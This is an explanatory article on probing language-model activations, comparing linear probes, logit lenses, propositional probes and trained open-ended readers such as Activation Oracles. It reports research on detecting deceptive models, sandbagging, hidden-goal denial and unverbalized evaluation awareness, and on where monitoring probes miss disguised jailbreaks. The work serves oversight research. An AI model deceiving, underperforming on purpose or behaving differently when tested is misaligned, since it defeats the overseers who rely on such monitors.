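# Open-ended natural-language probes of model activations compared with scalar and single-token probes

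## Activations, linear probes and single-token readouts

A probe is a tool that reads the numbers a large language model computes internally and reports something about them. The most common kind, the scalar probe, returns one number for one property that its builders chose in advance, such as a score for whether the model's last statement was false. Single-token readouts, such as the well-known logit lens, return words from the model's own vocabulary. Newer open-ended probes pass the same numbers to a second language model, which answers an open-ended question about them in sentences.

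Much of the interest in probes comes from safety work. A model's written output can be false or incomplete, so people who monitor a model want evidence that does not depend on what it writes. The model being examined is called the target model, and its internal numbers are called its activations.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Both steps compute an update and add it to the vector already there. With hₗ for the vector after layer l, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding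 AI from the Inside*, writes a layer as

h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and leaves out, for simplicity, the normalisation steps that rescale the vector along the way. Since layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token position, so a 40-layer model that reads 100 tokens computes 4,000 of them, each with thousands of numbers in a large model. After the last layer the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The next token comes from those scores.

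An activation encodes a property, such as the text being in French, if some function of the activation vector recovers that property on texts that weren't used to choose the function. No single coordinate has to represent the property, and individual coordinates often respond to several unrelated concepts. Much of the field instead works from the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the activation's length along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find good support for this hypothesis for some concepts, but substantial evidence against the claim that it holds for all of them.

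Encoding is also a weaker claim than use. Later layers may never draw on a piece of information that an outside tool can recover.

### The linear probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, and Yonatan Belinkov reviewed the method in 2022. The formula is short:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and w·h is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. The number b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The activation affects the score only through its position along the direction w.

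To find w and b, a researcher collects texts with known labels, y = 1 where the property holds and y = 0 where it does not, runs them through the target model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. The target model's own weights stay fixed. Training then searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [ y log(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − score) ]

which grows steeply when the probe gives a confident score to an example on the wrong side. Each step of gradient descent adds a little of every positive activation to w and subtracts a little of every negative one, in proportion to how far each score is from its label. This is ordinary logistic regression. It has a weakness at this scale, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point out: with fewer examples than coordinates, many different directions fit the same training set. A penalty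 on large weights narrows the choice without settling it.

The researcher must also choose which token positions to read. Some probes average the activations over all tokens of a text, and others use only the activation at the last token. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses the activation at the token where the model states the fact in question.

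The difference-of-means variant involves no optimisation and sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones.

Suppose a toy model has activations of three numbers, and we want a probe that detects false statements. Two false statements give (3, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 4), with mean (2, 0, 3). Two true statements give (1, 2, 0) and (−1, 0, 2), with mean (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the true mean from the false mean gives w = (2, −1, 2). The false statements then have w·h of 9 and 11, and the true ones 0 and 2. The group averages are 10 and 1, so setting b to −5.5 puts zero halfway between them. For a new statement with h = (2, 1, 2), the weighted sum is 4 − 1 + 4 = 7. Adding b leaves 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, which is above 0.5, so the probe classifies the statement as false. The 0.82 can't be read as the probability that the statement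 is false, because nothing in this construction matched scores to observed frequencies.

### Thresholds and AUROC

A probe flags an input when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both recall (the share of true cases flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. Other studies fix the false-positive rate. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, uses the threshold at which a probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

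AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe separates two classes without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the two classes in the wrong order.

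A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector, because a monitor that processes millions of harmless messages needs a low false-positive rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents has an AUROC of 0.979, but it catches 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a threshold set for 2% false positives and 18.9% at 1%.

Probe scores should also be compared with those of random directions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) fits difference-of-means and logistic-regression probes to two models' activations in a deception-recognition task, and reports an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. Shuffling the labels lowers this to about 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But the 95th percentile for random directions on the same activations is 0.75 to 0.87, so a probe AUROC of 0.85 would have meant very little.

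### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A single-token readout needs no labels. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as though it had come out of the last one:

logits = W · norm(hₗ)

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W its unembedding matrix. The user then reads off the highest-ranked tokens. Take the toy activation (2, 1, 2) again, with a vocabulary of three tokens whose rows in W are (1, 0, 1) for "Paris", (1, 1, 0) for "London" and (0, 1, 0) for "the". One common normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, here √3, and the three logits come to 2.31, 1.73 and 0.58. Converted to probabilities, they give 58% for "Paris", 32% for "London" and 10% for "the".

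Repeating this at every layer shows how a prediction develops. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C may enter the top twenty predictions at layer 6, and it ranks first by the last layer.

The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the final one, and often they do not. In the tuned lens, Nora Belrose and colleagues correct for this with a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) for each layer:

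logits = W · norm(Aₗhₗ + cₗ)

Training chooses Aₗ and cₗ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting token distribution and the model's actual output distribution. This makes the readout cleaner, but it also shifts the readout towards the model's eventual output and can miss intermediate steps that the plain logit lens still shows. The Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026) replaces the learned map with the average effect that a small change in the activation has on the final layer.

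These lenses can only rank single tokens from the model's vocabulary. A term such as "photoperiodism" spans several tokens, so when a readout ranks "photo" first, the reader can't tell whether the activation concerns plants or cameras.

### Sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors

Two other tools serve as baselines when probes are compared. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that researchers hope a sparse enough code will split an activation into concepts that people can interpret one at a time.

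Researchers use a steering vector to change a model's activations rather than read them. They add a multiple of a direction v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv, and check whether the output changes. The direction is often a difference of means. It can also be the w of a linear probe, which gives researchers a way to test whether the model uses what the probe found.

### What scalar probes achieve alone

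*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to detect deception in six Qwen and DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the final token to tell the two apart. Accuracy stayed under 70% for models below 3 billion parameters, and reached about 80% for the ordinary 7- and 14-billion models and about 90% for the 7-billion DeepSeek reasoning model. Accuracy peaked around two thirds of the way through the layers. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations, a new probe fitted to what remained still worked. They could repeat this dozens of times in the larger models, so deception in this data has no single direction. However, the models were following instructions to argue for a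 wrong answer, which Boxo and colleagues concede may differ from deception proper.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes under harder conditions. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on conversations, jailbreaks (prompts reworded to get past safeguards) and prompts of up to a million tokens.

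| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long-prompt attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 0.7% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 2.04% |

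The plain linear probe fails on long prompts because averaging dilutes a short harmful request with the harmless text around it. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight, but it also loses the signal at that length. A probe that takes the highest average over windows of ten tokens performs nearly as well as a full language model, but it still returns only one number. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of prompts where the probe was uncertain gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. Rewritten prompts remain a serious weakness. When another model disguised each attack as a story, the windowed probe missed 42% of attacks and Flash missed 21%.

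Probes work better with more training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. They trained probes on 152,980 of them and tested the probes on AI agents with a hidden side task. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one test environment, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. Linear probes, averaged over several layers, came within 0.05 of more elaborate designs on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 compared with 0.98.

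Results like these do not carry over reliably to other kinds of lie. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer, according to the benchmark's tests. Al Zami and colleagues report that the benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores an AUROC of 0.12 there, far worse than guessing. A probe fitted the same way at the middle layer ranks these lies well but flags none of them at the 1% threshold. Checking only whether the reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916, so a good score on this set may reflect wording. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly reports that deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one of two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and failed on the other.

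Activations may not add anything to simpler signals. For detecting hallucinations, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that the model's confidence in its own output matches or beats a probe at every model size above 410 million parameters. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can flag a likely hallucination before the model has written anything.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared a probe with a single-token readout, in a test where the transcript alone cannot show whether the model is lying. They took eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and asked each about its real goal or about one it did not have. A small transformer probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. Across all eight, its median AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.913 for a readout of how strongly the model favored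 "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had answered truthfully. In every trial, the investigators had to name the suspected goal themselves before there was a denial to score.

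## What changes when the answer is a sentence

An open-ended probe is a language model, called the reader model, that takes an activation and a question in ordinary language and returns an answer of any length. Investigators can therefore ask what the studied model's goal is without first naming a suspected goal.

| Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar probe | An activation | One number |
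| Single-token readout | An activation | A ranking of vocabulary tokens |
| Open-ended probe | An activation and a question | Text |

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) coined the name LatentQA for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They argue that scalar and single-token outputs limit the range of behaviours that probes can detect. One of their examples is asking what biases a model has about a user, given its activations on that user's biography.

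In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, the target model has a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person, and the reader has to work out who from the activations on the user's messages. They leave linear probes out of this comparison because a probe would need a list of the candidates in advance.

The claim is true of the usual linear probe, but it combines four differences, and classic probes can have most of them at least in part.

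### Four differences behind one claim

With an open-ended probe, the user chooses the question at query time. A bank of classic probes, each trained for one property, gives some of this freedom, since the user can choose which one to run. The Jacobian lens is in effect a very large bank, because it assigns each vocabulary token a direction in activation space, and the score along that direction works as a probe for the token.

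A classic probe can take its question in words. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) write a proposition as a sentence, such as one saying that the second beaker holds a certain amount of a certain colour. A language model encodes the sentence, and a trained classifier compares this encoding with the activations for that beaker. But the sentences follow fixed templates, and the classifier picks from a list of possible states.

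An open-ended probe's answer also isn't limited to a fixed set of labels. A multi-class probe can choose among several labels by fitting one direction for each and returning the one with the highest score, but researchers must choose the labels before training. In the persona test, the list is used only after the reader has answered. Another language model, GPT-4, then uses the answer to pick the most likely of 25 personas, none of which appeared in the reader's training data.

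A linear probe can miss a property that is encoded nonlinearly. If a property holds exactly when two coordinates of the activation have the same sign, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four sign combinations correctly, while the product of the two coordinates gets all four right. A classic probe can be nonlinear too, like the small transformer that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on false denials. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) test a quadratic probe in *A Bag of Concepts?* for the same reason. They also caution that a probe's accuracy can reflect its own expressive power rather than the structure of the activations, because a flexible enough probe may compute the property instead of finding it. A reader model is far more flexible than any of these probes. Pan and colleagues, for example, use a full copy of the target model as the reader and insert the activations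 at its lowest layer to give it as many processing steps as possible.

Of the reader model's advantages, world knowledge is the one that classic probes share least. When all the candidate personas were scientists, Pan and colleagues asked the reader for the assistant's most famous discovery. An activation might identify Alan Turing without containing anything about his work, and the reader would then supply the discovery from its own training. With a linear probe, the person who labels the data has to supply that knowledge. But the same knowledge also lets the reader produce a plausible answer with little help from the activation, a problem that linear probes hardly have.

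### Propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a probe that needs no reader model and returns short logical statements rather than full sentences. For the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." it returns LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). Separate yes/no probes for the two names and two countries couldn't show who lives where, because all four words would still be there if Alice and Bob swapped countries. The propositional probe also has to recover which country belongs to which person, a relation called binding.

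Four multi-class linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods, read the activation at every token from layer 20 of Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer model. Each probe returns the value whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation, or nothing if no dot product exceeds a threshold. The direction for a value is the mean activation for that value minus the average over all values, which extends the difference-of-means probe to many classes. For each country, occupation or food detected, a lookup step selects the name most strongly bound to it.

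To measure how strongly two words are bound, Feng and colleagues treat each activation as a sum of two parts:

h(Alice) = f(Alice) + b₁

h(Laos) = g(Laos) + c₁

Here f and g represent the words themselves, while b₁ and c₁ mark them as belonging together. Bob and Peru have the markers b₂ and c₂. To look for the markers, the researchers first move each pair to its midpoint, which leaves the model at chance (0.5) between Laos and Peru. They then shift the name activations along a direction x and the country activations along a direction y, and measure whether the right answer becomes more likely. The second derivatives of that probability show which pairs of directions restore the binding. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions are enough, and the binding score is a weighted similarity between two activations within those fifty.

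Each test text describes two people with six propositions. On templated sentences like those used in training, the probe got all six right in 97% of texts. This fell to 55% on short stories and 26% on Spanish translations of the stories, although most individual propositions were still correct. The probe never got all six right when a random subspace replaced the binding subspace. For monitoring, the most interesting result is that when the instruction "Always answer the opposite." preceded the templated text, the probe was still entirely right in 98% of cases, while the model's own answers were entirely right in 7%.

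A classic probe can return structured statements, including combinations that were not in its training data. But it can only express three predicates and 14 to 60 values per domain. If a story mentions that Alice plays the violin, the probe has no output for that fact. The binding score is also noisy, and in a text about three people it did not clearly separate the second from the third. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a binding subspace whose position varies between contexts, which suggests that a single fixed projection may not be enough for richer texts.

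### How many bits an answer can carry

An output with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits of information. This gives

a yes/no verdict: log₂ 2 = 1 bit

one token from a vocabulary of 128,000: log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits

twenty tokens: 20 × 17 = 340 bits

The large apparent advantage of sentences comes partly from what the comparison leaves out. A probe score stored as a 16-bit number can carry up to 16 bits before thresholding. The ten highest-ranked tokens of a logit lens can carry about 170 bits, and a bank of 340 yes/no probes can carry up to 340, the same maximum as the twenty-token sentence. Propositional probes gain capacity by combining parts. If each of the four domains had 20 values, 80 directions and one binding rule could produce about ten billion different descriptions of two people, or 33 bits.

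These figures are also only upper limits on how much information the output can carry. To reach 340 bits, a reader would have to use every sequence of twenty tokens equally often, and nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. A reader that gives the same answer to every activation conveys no information about them, however long the answer is. In the persona test, the final choice among 25 candidates carries at most 4.6 bits, the same as a 25-way multi-class probe. Pan and colleagues' method had an advantage in that test because it didn't need the list of candidates during training, but counting bits doesn't measure that advantage.

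The activation sets a limit of its own. Let X be some fact about the target's state that varies from input to input, h the activation and A the reader's answer. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; h)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It holds because the reader computes A from h, a question and its own fixed weights, and neither the question nor the weights depend on X. Suppose the target is imitating either Alan Turing or Claude Shannon, and the activation leaves the two equally likely. A reader that knows both biographies by heart will still be right only half the time. It may have learned general facts about the target during training, but those are the same for every activation and can't settle this case.

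A better reader can get closer to the limit. An activation in Tulu-2-13b, stored at 16 bits per number, is 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 bits. Probably only a small part of that is meaningful, but a twenty-token answer can hold less than half a percent of the total. Further questions can bring out more, up to the same limit for each answer.

### Turning the answer back into a score

The comparison also works in the other direction, since anyone can turn an open-ended probe into a scalar probe. The user fixes a yes/no question q and, instead of letting the reader write, takes the difference between two of its logits:

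s(h) = logit("yes" | h, q) − logit("no" | h, q)

This function takes an activation and returns one number, so thresholds and AUROC apply to it as they do to any other scalar probe. A linear probe has fixed weights w, and the reader's equivalent is the gradient of s with respect to h, which changes from one activation to the next. In practice, the more important change is that the wording of q specifies the property, instead of w. Building the probe therefore requires no labelled examples, although testing whether it works still does.

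Pan and colleagues use the same idea with whole answers. The reader's log-probability for a given answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens:

log P(answer | h, q) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | h, q, earlier tokens)

The likelihood of a desired answer is again a number, and it has a gradient with respect to the activation. To reduce bias in the target model, researchers ask whether the activation is biased and follow the gradient that makes the answer "No" more likely. They then apply the resulting changes to the target's weights.

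In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared a scalar version of a reader with older methods. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognises that it is being tested, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. The sign provides a label for each conversation. Their reader was an Activation Oracle (AO), a model trained on a broad mixture of tasks over activations. They asked it whether Qwen believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and took the logit difference between those two words.

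A model that answers questions about activations may favour whichever option the question mentions first, so each question was also asked with the options reversed, and the two scores were averaged. Suppose "evaluation" leads by 1.2 when it is named first and trails by 0.6 when it is named second. The average is a lead of 0.3, so 0.9 of the original 1.2 came from word order. A linear probe doesn't have this problem because it isn't given a worded question.

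Donnelly and colleagues compared the oracle with ten linear probes and 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, all on activations from before the sign appears. No method was consistently better than chance, perhaps partly because of the word "evaluation". Without extra instructions, the model added its sign to 90.8% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to none on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that is also a test. The model may be recognising something closer to "this is an exam question", in which case asking the oracle about evaluation measures a somewhat different property. The linear probes may have had a similar mismatch, since the researchers built them from examples of evaluation and test awareness.

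### How much of an activation has words

Text can record a whole activation by listing its numbers, but it is harder to determine how much of the activation corresponds to concepts that have names. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which contents a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The token directions of their Jacobian lens mark what the model is disposed to say, now or later. They define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of these directions can reconstruct.

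The J-space component is small. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. For vectors that represent a single concept, the median share is 6 to 7%. Yet this component has most of the influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced the concept it had chosen with another. When they swapped only the J-space component, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, rescaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials.

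A model can also use information that isn't currently in a form it can report. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, so it was evidently keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and an edit that changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When asked for the line length instead, the model answered 46. Numbers now appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same edit changed the answer to 65. The pattern held across eleven passages.

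An open-ended probe can't bring information forward in this way, because the target has already computed the activation when the user asks, and only the reader receives the question. But the reader also receives the whole activation, including the 90% or more outside the J-space, so it may be able to describe information that the target wasn't ready to output.

Some information outside the J-space is clearly readable. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether three open-weight models represent who did what to whom, as in a doctor treating a nurse or the reverse. Linear probes recovered the roles almost perfectly from the full activation, but did worse on the J-space component than on a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that reads only the lens would therefore have trouble distinguishing a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model, since the same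 words are active in both cases. A sentence can easily express the difference, but whether a reader model gets it right depends on whether it learned during training to use the part of the activation outside the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues expect free-text readers to express relations and multi-word concepts that their lens cannot, but also to use more compute and carry a greater risk of confabulation (fluent statements that the activation doesn't support). At some positions, the top tokens from their lens make no sense to them, and they don't know whether this is noise, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise. They can at least see from the odd tokens that something is unclear, whereas a free-text reader would probably return a fluent sentence there too.

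## How a language model is trained to answer questions about activations

The earliest open-ended probes involved no training. A language model works on activations at every layer, so a copy of the target model may already be able to describe an activation that a researcher inserts in the right place. Patchscopes, by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, and SelfIE, by Haozhe Chen and colleagues, appeared in 2024 and rely on this ability. Later methods also insert activations into a copy of the model, but they train the copy to interpret them.

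### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Suppose a researcher runs the target model on a sentence about Japan and saves the activation at the word "Japan". With Patchscopes, the researcher then runs a copy of the model on a second prompt, "The official currency of x", and replaces the copy's activation at the placeholder x with the saved one. The copy continues the sentence as usual. If it outputs "is the yen", the saved activation probably identified Japan, and the copy's weights supplied the currency.

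It is difficult to choose where to insert the activation. The bottom of the copy normally receives token embeddings, the starting vectors for each token. After many layers of updates, an activation can differ from every embedding in both length and direction. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that vectors at the bottom of the network point in quite different directions from those in later layers, whereas after the first layer the directions change little from one layer to the next. A copy that receives a middle-layer activation at the bottom must therefore process a kind of vector that it did not receive there in training. Inserting the activation at the layer it came from avoids this mismatch but leaves fewer layers in which the copy can combine it with the prompt.

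Untrained readers work, but unreliably. Pan and colleagues gave Patchscopes activations for phrases such as an athlete's name and tested whether it could produce a related fact, such as the person's sport. Across six kinds of fact, Patchscopes averaged 32% accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 51% on athletes' positions and 24% on currencies. The reader they trained averaged 70%. On Gemma-3-4B, SelfIE identified 24% of the personas in the easier version of their persona test, compared with 90% for the trained reader.

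Part of the gap may come from the prompts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that untrained models scored close to chance on yes/no questions about activations. They suspect that the models are sensitive to the prompt's format rather than incapable of the task. For a user, the effect is much the same, because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell which prompt works.

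### Training data for Latent Interpretation Tuning

Training a model to answer questions about activations requires correct answers, but nobody can work these out by looking at an activation. In Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), Pan and colleagues obtain them by controlling the target model's input.

The researchers observed that most prompts produce nothing worth asking about. If a user asks what colour the sky is, for example, the model answers in its default style. So they put an instruction, called the control, before the user's message, called the stimulus. In their running example, the control is "Imagine you are a pirate", the stimulus is "What color is the sky?", and the model replies "It be blue, matey". Another language model then reads the conversation and writes a question and its answer, here "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The researchers run the target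 model on the prompt, save its activations as a set of vectors, and pair them with the question and answer.

OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of this material. It extended hand-written lists of controls, turned each control into a short dialogue, and wrote two kinds of question. Descriptive questions are about the control itself, while reasoning questions are about what follows from it, such as how a model told to express despair through paradoxes would respond to a question about hope. The final dataset has 16,732 items, of which 4,670 concern goals, 3,359 personas, and 8,703 facts given to the model in its context.

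The instructions to o1-preview are also meant to keep the answer out of the stimulus, since the reader model could otherwise learn to guess it from the topic of the conversation. For example, when the goal is to ask a paradoxical question, the user message may invite the assistant to share a thought but may not mention an interest in brain teasers.

However, a model writes the answers from the text alone, without access to the activations. A training item is accurate only if the target model took in the control and still represents it at the tokens whose activations the reader gets. Otherwise, training rewards the reader for guessing. Pan and colleagues noticed that their target model didn't always obey a plain "Imagine you are" instruction, which is one version of this problem. They made the instructions more emphatic and had the stronger model write whole conversations, including the assistant's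 replies. But in those conversations, the target's activations come from processing a reply that another model wrote.

### Masking and the three data types

Early reader models often failed to generalise, and Pan and colleagues suspected that they were taking a shortcut. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the activation at the word "pirate" still contains the word's starting vector. A reader given this activation can answer by recognising the word, without learning how the target model represents a persona.

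They therefore hide, or "mask" in their terms, the control's activations in part of the data. In the pirate example, the reader then receives only the vectors for "What color is the sky?" These vectors still contain information about the control because the target's attention steps have carried it forward to the later tokens. Attention may also have carried forward the word "pirate" itself, so masking blocks the easiest shortcut but may leave others.

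The dataset combines three types of item. One published example has a control that asks for a brief sense of triumphant hubris, and a user who is hesitant about setting ambitious goals:

| Data type | Activations the reader receives | Question in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The instruction | How does the assistant craft its responses? |
| Stimulus | The user's message only | How will the model talk about past difficulties? |
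| Stimulus and completion | The user's message and the reply | How should it contribute to a talk about realistic expectations? |

Items that include the control train the reader to decode properties that are explicit in the prompt. Items with only the stimulus train it to predict behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Completion items cover conversations in which the assistant has already replied.

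### From layer 15 to layer 0

Pan and colleagues' reader is a copy of the target. They train it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small matrices that are added to them. The reader's input is one placeholder question mark for each saved activation, followed by the question. As the reader runs, the saved activations replace its own vectors at the placeholders. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the correct answer.

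Suppose "Like a pirate" consists of three tokens, and the reader gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Gradient descent changes the LoRA matrices to increase these probabilities, but doesn't change the target's computation.

The researchers tried layers 0, 7, 15, 22 and 30 both for reading the activation and for inserting it, and trained a reader for each of the 25 combinations. Reading from layer 15 and inserting at layer 0 gave the lowest error on held-out questions, at 1.013. Reading from layer 0 gave 1.165, probably because the target has done little processing by then. Inserting at layer 30 gave 1.269, since almost no layers are left to process the activation. Inserting at layer 7 was nearly as good as layer 0, at 1.017. The mismatch that affects Patchscopes is still present when a layer-15 activation is inserted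 at layer 0, but the reader has thousands of examples to learn the unfamiliar format from.

### How Activation Oracles receive activations

LIT trains its reader only on questions about the instructions and context given to an assistant. Karvonen and colleagues developed the Activation Oracle to also answer questions very unlike those in its training data. They kept LIT's basic design but changed how activations enter the model and added two training tasks.

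An oracle's prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The number is the layer that the activations come from, and each question mark is a placeholder for one activation. The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. Then the activation v is added to the vector h that the oracle has computed at the placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here |h| is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Dividing v by its own length and multiplying by |h| gives a vector with the same length as h, which is then added to h. For example, the toy activation v = (2, 1, 2) has length 3, and the placeholder vector h = (0, 6, 0) has length 6. Scaling v to length 6 gives (4, 2, 4), and adding this to h gives h′ = (4, 8, 4).

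An activation of (20, 10, 20) would give the same result. This scaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, which differ greatly in length, without separate calibration. But it also discards the activation's length. Researchers also give oracles the difference between two models' activations, and after scaling, a tiny difference has the same length as a large one.

Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew during training to 20 times their normal length when the insertion was after the first layer, and to 100,000 times when it was after the second. Adding a vector of matched length prevented this growth. For Llama-3.3-70B, inserting after the second layer gave 1 to 11% better results on three tests than inserting after the first. For two smaller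 models, the choice of layer did not affect the training loss. The exact method may not matter much, since the oracle Karvonen and colleagues built for Claude Haiku 3.5 replaces the vector at the bottom layer and also works.

### The training mixture

The oracle trains on about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | Activations come from | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting neighbouring text | 600,000 | Web pages and chat logs | The tokens just before or after |
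| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Seven labelled datasets | Yes or no |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Pan and colleagues' conversations | A phrase or sentence |

To make an example for the text-prediction task, the researchers take a passage, collect the activations of one token or a short run of tokens, and ask the oracle to predict a given number of tokens either before or after them. The oracle never has to predict a token whose activations it receives. No human or model has to write the answers, so any collection of text can supply as many examples as the researchers want.

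The classification task covers sentiment, verb tense, the truth of simple statements, named entities and similar properties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 wordings of each question, so that the oracle would learn to read the question rather than memorise one phrase. Two thirds of these examples give the oracle a single activation, because with activations for a whole text it could solve many of the tasks by text inversion, which means recovering the input text and answering from that. The position varies between one and five tokens before the end, because oracles trained on one fixed position generalised poorly.

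Only 6.4% of the training mixture consists of open questions with answers in words. Most of the training therefore teaches the oracle to extract information from activations, and a small part teaches it to discuss that information.

An oracle is the target model plus a LoRA adapter, so one copy of the target's weights can serve both models. During training, the code switches the adapter off to compute the target's activations and on again to train the oracle. This avoids storing the activations and keeps the compute requirements low. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and training one for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 processor-hours on the newer H200. All the training activations came from the original models, but Karvonen and colleagues later used the oracles on fine-tuned versions, for instance to recover a secret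 word that a model had been trained to hide.

### What larger models and more varied data added

Pan and colleagues repeated their persona test with Llama models of three sizes. In the hard version, all the candidates are scientists. Random guessing would get 4% right in either version.

| Model size | Easy personas identified | Hard personas identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 30% | 12% |
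| 3 billion | 96% | 88% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 92% |

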